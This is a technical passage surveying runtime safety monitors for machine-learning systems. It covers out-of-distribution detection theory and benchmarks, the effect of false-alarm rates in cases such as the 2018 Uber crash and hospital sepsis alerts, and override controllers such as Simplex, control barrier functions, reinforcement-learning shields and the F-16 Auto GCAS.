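p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / [π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | familiar)].

Li and colleagues use two bell curves to show that two measurements can be equally rare among familiar inputs but differ in how likely they are to be unfamiliar. Suppose familiar measurements centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds are equally common. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, about 0.054, so even a perfect model of that density would treat them alike. But a measurement of 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while a measurement of −2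 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.

Density can also reflect distinctions that don't matter. If a dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures this would rate every dog as more unusual than every cat, which doesn't help detect an unfamiliar object such as a bus. Density also depends on how the data are expressed, so replacing brightness with its logarithm can change which inputs look rare.

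The experiments support this argument. Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of image features fit the familiar data less well, and it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. A modern image generator did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals but failed badly with pictures of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

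### When detection is mathematically possible

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. It defines detection as learnable if the expected error approaches the lowest the chosen type of model can achieve as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

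Detection is not learnable if these combinations are unrestricted. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same picture can come from either, no rule can be right in both cases, and the better choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, which cannot be determined from the training data. Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in general for models of limited capacity. For a standard type of neural network, it becomes learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but far too large for this to help in practice.

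Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the model's capacity and found that a lack of overlap still was not enough. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many familiar distributions. A detector that allows for all of them must reject many familiar inputs, while one that guesses may accept unfamiliar ones. Stronger assumptions make detection possible:

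| What the developer can assume | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | Not in general |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes, with none of their probability concentrated on its edge | Yes |

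If unfamiliar inputs are known to lie at least some minimum distance from all familiar ones, a detector can accept every input closer than that distance to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill the familiar region. However, filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. If ten examples cover a one-dimensional region, a similar two-dimensional region needs about a hundred, and each further dimension multiplies the number by about ten.

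Under the assumptions about distance and smoothness, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough if they also know a limit on the size of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no such number exists in general for a region without dents or holes, even with a size limit. The detector can still learn, but it will need far more examples for some distributions than for others.

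Fang and colleagues also studied the more practical case in which only finitely many distributions of familiar inputs are possible. They showed that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input that may accompany them. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. The theorems do not rule out useful detectors, because real data may be much easier to handle than the worst cases in the proofs.

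### Where detectors help

Detectors are most useful when developers know which surprises are likely. For example, a car company can collect pictures from dirty lenses and failing cameras and train a detector to recognise them. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class for unfamiliar inputs can work if its examples represent what the system will meet, but they doubt that this is realistic for driving, where surprises keep changing.

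Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of this benefit carries over to other unfamiliar inputs. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, they fitted detectors to unfamiliar datasets, then tested them on either new pictures from those datasets or a dataset they had left out. The table compares their largest simple detector, which could use all of a network's features, with a score that needed no unfamiliar data.

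| Familiar data | AUROC on a dataset used in fitting | AUROC on an unseen dataset | AUROC with no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Most of the apparent gain from fitting the detector came from recognising a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, fitting even made the detector worse at detecting images from other datasets. Tuning a single setting on a separate validation dataset did not have this effect, so this usual practice seems sound.

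Training on many kinds of pictures also helps, because the network learns more features that it can use to tell them apart. In Li and colleagues' tests on one difficult dataset, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 83% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 56% for the very large network trained on internet-scale data. Some of this advantage may come from training data that already contains the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Such overlap inflates benchmark results, but it also helps if the same objects later appear on the road.

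Large shifts are the easiest to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier. On photographs of plants outside the classifier's classes, the best detector had an FPR95 of 1.2%. This is far below the average of over 60% in Li and colleagues' tests, which covered weaker networks and only detectors that use the class scores. Rozumnyi and colleagues also picked the best detector separately for each dataset, which developers cannot do for kinds of input they have not yet encountered.

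Their new benchmark is much harder. It consists of 655 pictures that ImageNet's creators had mistakenly placed in one of the 1,000 classes. For example, a Denison barb, a small fish, was labelled as an electric ray. Human annotators confirmed that each picture showed something that belonged to none of the classes.

| Unfamiliar pictures | FPR95 of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, an earlier set with individually checked pictures | 16.9% |
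| Textures | 21.2% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These look-alikes had already misled people, so they do not show how a detector would do on a typical unexpected input. But they show that a low error rate on plants is little evidence of how it would do on harder cases. A network with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers, about 20 times as many, reduced the figure only to 64.4%.

The best practical results came from models that compare pictures with written labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues added a list of negative labels, which name things outside the 1,000 classes, and scored each picture by

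s(x) = A(x) / [A(x) + B(x)],

where A(x) is the picture's total similarity to the names of known classes and B(x) is its total similarity to the negative labels. A picture of a barb should score low if "barb" is on the negative list. For every known class, a language model suggested 20 similar things that might be mistaken for it, which produced about 19,600 negative labels. This lowered the FPR95 to about 51% with the best image model.

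When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the figure fell to 6%. With the right names, the image model could therefore distinguish most of the objects, but the detector lacked a complete list of what might appear. A language model can extend the list far beyond what an engineer would think of, but the detector still missed about half the look-alikes.

### What kind of surprise?

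The right response to an alarm depends on what kind of shift caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) found that common scores separated familiar pictures from images altered by an attack, butterflies and handwritten digits, but gave overlapping values to these different kinds of unfamiliar picture. It also proved that, except in special cases, any single score has this weakness. This is because two different shifts can produce exactly the same pattern of scores when different inputs share the same score.

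Jaziri and colleagues' alternative uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The method takes several measurements as the model processes an input at different noise levels, so changes in fine detail and in overall structure can affect the measurements differently. They report that it matches or beats leading detectors and can also classify the type of shift. But repeated denoising takes much more computation than reading a confidence score, which could be a problem for a moving car.

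## Detecting errors, and the price of false alarms

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the errors that a model makes on familiar ones. To measure how many, Guérin and colleagues ran two networks on 27 mixtures of ordinary pictures with new kinds of object, altered pictures or attacks. They simulated a perfect detector by rejecting every picture labelled as unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. With altered pictures and attacks, it missed even more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

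The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of familiar pictures correctly, and one picture in a hundred shows an object it has no label for. In 10,000 pictures, it makes 100 errors on unfamiliar objects and about 624 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only the first 100, or about 14% of the total.

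Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's wrong answers it rejects. This needs no extra data, because developers can find the model's errors using a labelled test set. Judging monitors this way can also change which one looks best. Of the six they compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

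Outside-the-Box records the network's internal values for the training pictures and draws the smallest box that contains them. It then rejects any input whose values fall outside the box. A few odd training pictures can make the box much larger, and misclassified pictures are often odd. Leaving out the misclassified pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

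A monitor can also learn directly from the model's failures. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) added haze and blur of many strengths to pictures of road signs and measured a sign classifier's accuracy at each strength. They then trained a second network to recognise three levels of risk. If the expected accuracy is above 70%, the car drives normally. Between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it switches off self-driving. This monitor learns how haze affects the classifier's accuracy, which matters more than whether haze is unusual. But developers still have to think of haze and blur beforehand.

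### Predicting a collision

A wrong answer may do no harm, so some monitors predict accidents rather than errors. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the movements differed greatly from those in training, but the pole stayed up.

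They define safety as keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. The margin of safety is

ρ = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|),

where θ is the pole's angle and x the cart's position. If ρ is positive, the system stays safe throughout. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed.

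Lin and colleagues' monitor uses a car's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five. It calculates the smallest margin along the predicted path and raises an alarm if that margin is less than an allowance for prediction errors. For example, it raises an alarm if the smallest margin is 0.5 metres and the allowance is 0.6 metres.

The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which does not assume that new data resemble the old. The method aims for a miss rate δ, here 10%, where a miss means that the prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance. After each step it updates a working rate δ_t:

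δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.005. A miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which increases the allowance. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss and the long-run miss rate settles near one in ten. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses may cluster at difficult moments, such as sharp corners.

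The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated car that had lost five of its 21 lidar beams. They also retrained the path predictor on the cases it had predicted badly in the new conditions.

| Monitor | Safety violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction alone | 48% | 100% |
| With the adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% |
| With the allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% |

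The complete monitor gave an average warning of 4.75 time steps, out of a maximum of five. But it needed experience of the damaged sensor first, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. On a simulated racetrack with up to five other cars, 41% of its alarms were false.

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and all the obstacles. This lets them study prediction separately from perception, but perception often fails in unfamiliar situations. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate a comfortable margin to the nearest detected obstacle.

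### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested perception monitoring with their runway detector, which has three monitors. One checks the ODD, another checks four image properties (brightness, saturation, complexity and number of edges), and the third checks the model scope using boxes, like Outside-the-Box.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The detector had to draw a box around the runway, and the box had to closely match the correct one. If the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, the whole image counted as an error. The researchers measured each monitor's residual hazard and availability cost, as well as its safety gain, the share of all images on which it stops an error.

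The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's own error rate, which was 20.2%. Converted into approximate numbers of images, the results were:

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 447 | 0 |
| ODD | 102 | 345 | 352 |
| Image properties | 91 | 356 | 332 |
| Model scope | 89 | 358 | 146 |
| All three | 215 | 232 | 688 |

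Each monitor caught many errors that the others missed. Together they cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but their availability cost was 31.1%. Much of the improvement came from using fewer images. The detector was wrong on 232 of the 1,309 images that passed all three monitors, or 17.7%, only slightly better than its original error rate.

A monitor that rejected images at random would stop the same share of wrong answers as of right ones. The ODD monitor came close to this, stopping 23% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, as did the image-property monitor, with 20% and 19%. Only the model-scope monitor did clearly better than chance, with 20% and 8%. The ODD monitor is meant to reject images from outside the ODD even when the detector's answer is right, because the detector's safety case does not cover them. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors make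 the detector unavailable too often for use in safety-critical systems.

A second experiment used the same images, altered with brightness changes, fog, two kinds of blur and random noise. The image-property monitor rejected nearly every noisy image, while the model-scope monitor missed most of the errors.

| Noise | Errors with no monitor | Stopped by image properties | Stopped by model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
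| Light | 706 | 706 | 86 |
| Medium | 1,327 | 1,327 | 82 |
| Heavy | 1,805 | 1,805 | 104 |

The model-scope monitor depends on values that the detector computes, so noise that disturbs the detector disturbs the monitor too. The image-property monitor avoids this weakness by examining the image before the detector processes it. But it cannot distinguish noise that causes errors from noise that the detector can handle. With light noise, it rejected about 1,500 correct answers. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms because such disturbances are rare.

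The image-property monitor also missed some disturbances. With a medium "frosted blur", it stopped only 16% of the errors, because most of the blurred images still had normal values for all four properties. Adding the model-scope monitor raised the share to 29%.

### A flight test of an ODD monitor

An ODD monitor is more useful when the model actually fails outside its stated limits. The German Aerospace Center tested one for air taxis, which must not land while people are on the landing pad. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins at an airfield while a neural network checked its camera images for people. The ODD included heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

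Over 12 flights, the researchers deliberately flew too high, too low and too fast, and tilted the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587. In the whole sample, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images taken inside the ODD, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

In the runway experiment, by contrast, the detector was right on 78% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected and 80% of all images, so the stated limits did not separate the images it could handle from those it could not. The German limits fitted the network better, although the gap between results inside and outside them was also larger because some flights went far outside. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and a monitor that checks height, speed and angle cannot detect those misses.

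For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and image complexity barely changed, but the edge measure fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 in the clear images. A simple threshold on the edge measure could therefore have detected this fault.

The published comparison does not include the number of correct detections the ODD monitor discarded, so its effect on availability is unknown. The monitor was also not yet connected to the autopilot, so its alarms could not change the drone's flight.

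### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The runway detector erred on one image in five, so even a poor monitor had many errors to find. Dangerous situations are much rarer in a system that is ready for use, and this makes a larger share of its alarms false. If p is the share of cases that are dangerous, r the share of dangers that a monitor catches, and a the share of safe cases in which it raises an alarm, then

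share of alarms that are real = rp / [rp + a(1 − p)].

Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of safe ones. In a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 49,995 false alarms among the 999,900 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 530 would be real.

Catching every danger would hardly help, because only one alarm in 501 would be real even then. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise no more than about one false alarm per 10,500 safe cases.

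Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A monitor that examines ten camera images a second and wrongly rejects 5% of them raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers can require several rejections in a row before the alarm sounds, but this delays the response to a real danger.

Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. Slowing down slightly 530 times may be acceptable if it prevents one crash, but braking hard 530 times on a busy road could cause more crashes than it prevents.

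### Suppressed braking in the 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's behaviour from its recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

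| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
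| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early but failed to predict her path. Each time the system reclassified her, it did not use her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

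Uber had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the system could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the delay used most of the 1.2 seconds that remained.

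After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber dealt with false alarms by having the car hold back its own braking, which made the operator's attention more important because she was the main protection during that time.

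The car was a modified Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, not because of false alarms. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's systems available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's movement history when the classification changed, and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

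### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals face a similar problem with alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a widely used model in 2018. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

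Epic released a revised version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False alarms among visits without sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis |
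|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The model raised false alarms three times as often in Oregon as at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of the visits it flagged in Oregon involved sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

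The new version was better than the old one at all four health systems. When the old version also caught 60% of cases, only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. In the cases the new version caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the health system.

Counting visits leaves out much of the burden, because the model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts during one stay. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours. So many false alerts can lead to alert fatigue, in which people begin to ignore real alerts too.

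In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They counted six false alerts for every true one when they judged each stay by its highest score, but 24 when they judged each prediction separately. Clinicians did not see the alerts during the study, so the figures measure the potential burden on them and not their reactions. The hospitals also used Epic's general version of the model, whereas the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had adjusted it to their own patients.

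Many hospitals try to reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts for a while after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts often came from patients who later developed sepsis, so muting after those alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted an alert as false if sepsis began more than eight hours later, even though a clinician might have found such an early warning useful.

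## Override controllers that enforce safety limits

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time. In the Uber crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful. An override controller replaces or corrects any command that would take the system past a safety limit, without waiting for a person to act.

Engineers call the use of such override controllers runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain its appeal with an example from civil aviation, where the strictest rules allow only about one failure per billion flight hours. Developers usually cannot prove that a large neural network meets such a standard, but they may be able to prove it for a much simpler controller whose only task is to prevent accidents.

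### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted high-performance controller with a simple verified one. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts the state that the system would be in after one step of that command.
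3. The module checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command passes unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as a formula. If u_des is the desired command, u_b the backup command and C_S the set of safe states, the command that reaches the machine is

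u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

A state belongs to C_S only if the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. This excludes some states in which no accident has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no command can now prevent the collision.

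A system that starts in C_S is guaranteed to stay there, because at each step either the main controller's command keeps it in C_S or the backup controller takes over and does so. This holds regardless of how the main controller works, so if the main controller is a neural network, developers can retrain it without verifying the override controller again.

Engineers can calculate C_S in advance, but this is very hard for machines with many moving parts. They can instead simulate the recovery while the system runs. The simulation must end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

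With simulation, even the backup controller can be an unverified program. It proposes escape routes, and a trusted monitor checks each one. If the program fails to find a new safe route, the system follows the last one the monitor approved.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it takes over again as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. Many designs therefore keep the backup controller active until the system meets a separate condition.

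### A switch set for dry roads

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can. The car travels 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds the brakes take to respond. As in the earlier example of driving in fog, it then travels another v²/(2b) before stopping, where v is its speed and b is its braking deceleration.

| Road | Braking | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
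|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 4 m | 33 m | 37 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 4 m | 67 m | 71 m |

If the designers assumed a dry road, the backup controller takes over at 37 metres. On a wet road, braking at 3 m/s² over the remaining 33 metres removes only half of the car's kinetic energy, so the car hits the lorry at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

Every part of the car works as designed in this example. The decision module calculates correctly, and the backup controller brakes as hard as the road allows. The proof of safety is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. It also assumes that the car has detected the lorry, has measured the distance and speed correctly, and has working brakes.

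The designers could always assume a wet road, but the car would then have to leave 71 metres in dry weather too. With 40 metres of clear road ahead, its top speed would be about 54 km/h instead of 75 km/h.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then replaces it completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a measure h of the safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The override controller permits only commands that satisfy

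dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If α(h) = kh for some constant k, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^{−kt}, which never falls below zero.

The override controller picks the command u that satisfies the condition and, of those that do, is closest to the main controller's command, u_des. It does this by minimising ‖u − u_des‖², the squared difference between the two.

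For the car and the lorry, the margin is the distance d minus the braking distance, or h = d − v²/(2b). If the car's acceleration is a, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

With k set to 0.5 per second and dry-road braking of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s gets these limits (ignoring the delay):

| Distance to lorry | Margin h | What the controller permits |
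|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 46.7 m | Accelerating at up to 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Braking at 2 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | Braking at 3.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Braking at 5 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Braking at 6 m/s² |

The car starts to brake gently at a distance where a Simplex switch would not yet act. Hobbs and colleagues note that this smoothness makes the problem more complex and generally takes more computing power. The controller also still depends on the road surface. On a wet road, a car 60 metres from the lorry at this speed can no longer stop in time, but the controller still calculates a margin of 26.7 metres.

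### Shielding in reinforcement learning

An agent may try dangerous actions during reinforcement learning. A shield is an override controller that blocks these actions, often during training as well as afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. It can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses.

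Both versions require a model of how the environment responds to each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to generate this model automatically for small simulated grid worlds and compute the shield once, before training. In one world the agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava, and in another it has to escape an opponent. The second shield is computed as if the opponent always makes the worst possible move, so the agent does not have to learn to avoid the opponent through trial and error. The model is easy to generate because a program already contains all the rules of the grid world, but no such program exists for a city street.

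Since few actions are completely safe, many shields tolerate a small risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield that allows an action a in a state s if

P(safe for the next n steps | s, a) ≥ 1 − θ,

assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. They set the tolerated risk θ at 5%. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

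The shield's effectiveness depends heavily on n, the number of steps it looks ahead. In one simulated world, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, it let the agent take this road, and 40.1% of episodes became unsafe. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes became unsafe.

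Looking further ahead can also make an agent less useful. In another world, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. As the look-ahead rose from 6 to 200 steps, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Shields that revise their assumptions

With a fixed model, designers must assume either a dry road, which is sometimes dangerous, or a wet road, which is usually too cautious. Several recent designs instead learn about the environment while they run.

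Brorholt and colleagues' shield uses the agent's experience to estimate the initially unknown probability of each outcome of an action, and expresses each estimate as a range. For example, the estimated risk of an action might be between 10% and 30% when the designers tolerate at most 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

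A cautious shield can keep blocking safe actions because it treats untried actions much like dangerous ones. Blocking an action prevents the agent from collecting the data that might show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield whenever it explores at random, which happens on 5% of steps. This is acceptable in a simulation but would be hard to justify with passengers on board.

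A cautious shield did not always make the agent safer. In a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the shield sometimes kept the agent on an imperfect route that the agent had found early. Less explored routes looked riskier only because the shield had less data about them.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, take a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the driver's command and θ and φ are unknown constants (θ here is unrelated to the tolerated risk above). The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If B is the strongest braking the driver can command, the shield can count on braking of at least

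θ_low B − φ_high.

Suppose B is 6 m/s², and the shield begins with bounds of 0.6 and 0.6. These guarantee only 3 m/s² of braking, so at 20 m/s the shield allows 67 metres to stop. After measuring the train's response, it might tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.4, which guarantee 5 m/s² and reduce the distance to 40 metres. Feng and colleagues' method requires a proof that better knowledge never changes a state's classification from safe to unsafe.

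This works because θ and φ do not change during the journey. If ice suddenly weakened the brakes, the shield would overestimate their power based on earlier measurements. A second version handles one kind of change, a track whose slope varies. Each measurement puts a firm limit on the slope's effect at that spot, and the limit loosens with distance. The designers must still specify how quickly the effect can change along the track. A similar shield for road grip would have trouble at the edge of an icy patch, where grip can change within a metre.

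Other designs check whether their assumptions still hold. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that writes a shield's assumptions as logical statements and repairs the shield's rules when events contradict them. This can restore usefulness as well as safety, because a shield with false assumptions may block harmless actions and keep the agent from finishing its task.

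Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a Simplex system several backup controllers and work out the controllers' safe regions for the current conditions (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). The system remained safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults. It also protected a machine whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

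These shields adapt only within a range that their designers described beforehand. Brorholt and colleagues' shield learns how likely each outcome is, but needs a complete list of possible outcomes from the start. Feng and colleagues' first train shield learns how strong the brakes are, but assumes that the response is linear. An adaptive shield could let a car brake earlier in the rain, but it would not help with a hazard that its model cannot represent.

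### Auto GCAS, a protective system that works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected US Air Force F-16 fighter jets since late 2014. In this system, the pilot is the untrusted main controller. Fighter pilots can faint in tight turns or become disoriented, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

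Auto GCAS constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned the pilot, and his instructor called over the radio three times, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

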